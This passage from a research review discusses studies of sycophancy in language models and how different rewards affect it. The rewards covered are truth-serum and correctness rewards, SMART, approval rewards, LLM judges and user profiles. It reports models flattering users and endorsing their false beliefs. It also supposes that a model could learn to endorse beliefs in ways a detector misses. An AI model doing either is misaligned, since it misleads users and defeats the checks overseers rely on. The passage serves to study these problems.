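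Their study focused on a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The model gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns a higher reward if it is more common than the sampled responses predicted. This reward reduced the share of changed answers to 4 percent, about as low as rewarding correct answers did. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions, asked with and without the user's opinion, reduced the share to 1 percent with about one sixtieth of the computation used to train on the correctness reward.

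These results suggest that the choice of prompts may matter more than the use of a verifier. But they come from one run per method, and 100 test questions are too few to reliably distinguish 1, 4 and 5 percent. When Mytsyk and colleagues tried the Bayesian Truth Serum reward on four other models, only one had a clear reduction on the true-or-false questions. They did not repeat the correctness-only run on those models.

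The two studies disagree about the best method. Beigi and colleagues concluded that rewards for final answers were reaching a plateau and that SMART was much better. In Mytsyk and colleagues' tests, SMART reduced the share of changed answers only to 17 percent, while the correctness reward reduced it much further. This weakens the case that outcome rewards are close to their limit, but it doesn't refute the original result, because their version of SMART differed from the published one.

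Neither study included an approval reward, so nothing rewarded the model for agreeing, and nearly every false belief was checkable. The experiments show that an outcome reward can reduce sycophancy on the prompts it covers, but not how much of that reduction would remain if another reward favoured agreement.

### Flattery and advice

A model can flatter someone without getting anything wrong. Praise around a correct answer doesn't change the verifier's score, but it will raise the approval reward if people like it. Restricting the approval bonus to correct answers doesn't help, because the flattering reply and the plain one both qualify.

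Sycophantic advice is even harder to curb with outcome rewards, because there may be no answer to check. Someone who asks whether to cut off a friend may describe the quarrel unfairly, and a sycophantic reply would accept that description. On Yang and colleagues' advice test, the final training stage changed the scores of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 by about one point or less. For such requests, any improvement has to come from the human-approval rewards.

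People's preferences are a less serious obstacle than they may seem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly replies in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right.

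The sets differed more when the user was wrong. On false claims about moral or personal matters, voters in Chatbot Arena, who judge replies to their own prompts, favoured agreement by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by people in five countries, participants favoured disagreement by 2.3 points. Developers may therefore be able to reduce sycophancy by changing who compares the replies and what they ask those people to judge.

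Developers also use language models as judges, and the judges' instructions can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to make judges favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They had another model write scoring instructions for each value. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

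They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using either these instructions or ones that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for the opposite instructions and 37.9 percent for neutral ones. The gap between the first two grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end, so longer training might have widened it further. Better instructions can avoid adding to sycophancy, but in this experiment even those that discouraged agreement left the rate only one point below neutral.

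Shapira and colleagues' penalty for endorsing a false belief is a more direct remedy. If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher on approval, as in the illustration, a penalty of 0.5 is just enough to keep training from increasing sycophancy. But the developer needs a detector that recognises agreement, and users often imply their beliefs without stating them. A model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses, such as choosing which facts to mention.

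Pressure to agree can also come from information the user never typed into the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with a short profile of the user placed before the question, as an assistant with a memory might do. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Outcome training carried over poorly even to a new wording of the same challenge, so developers who want it to work with user profiles would probably have to include profiles in the training prompts.
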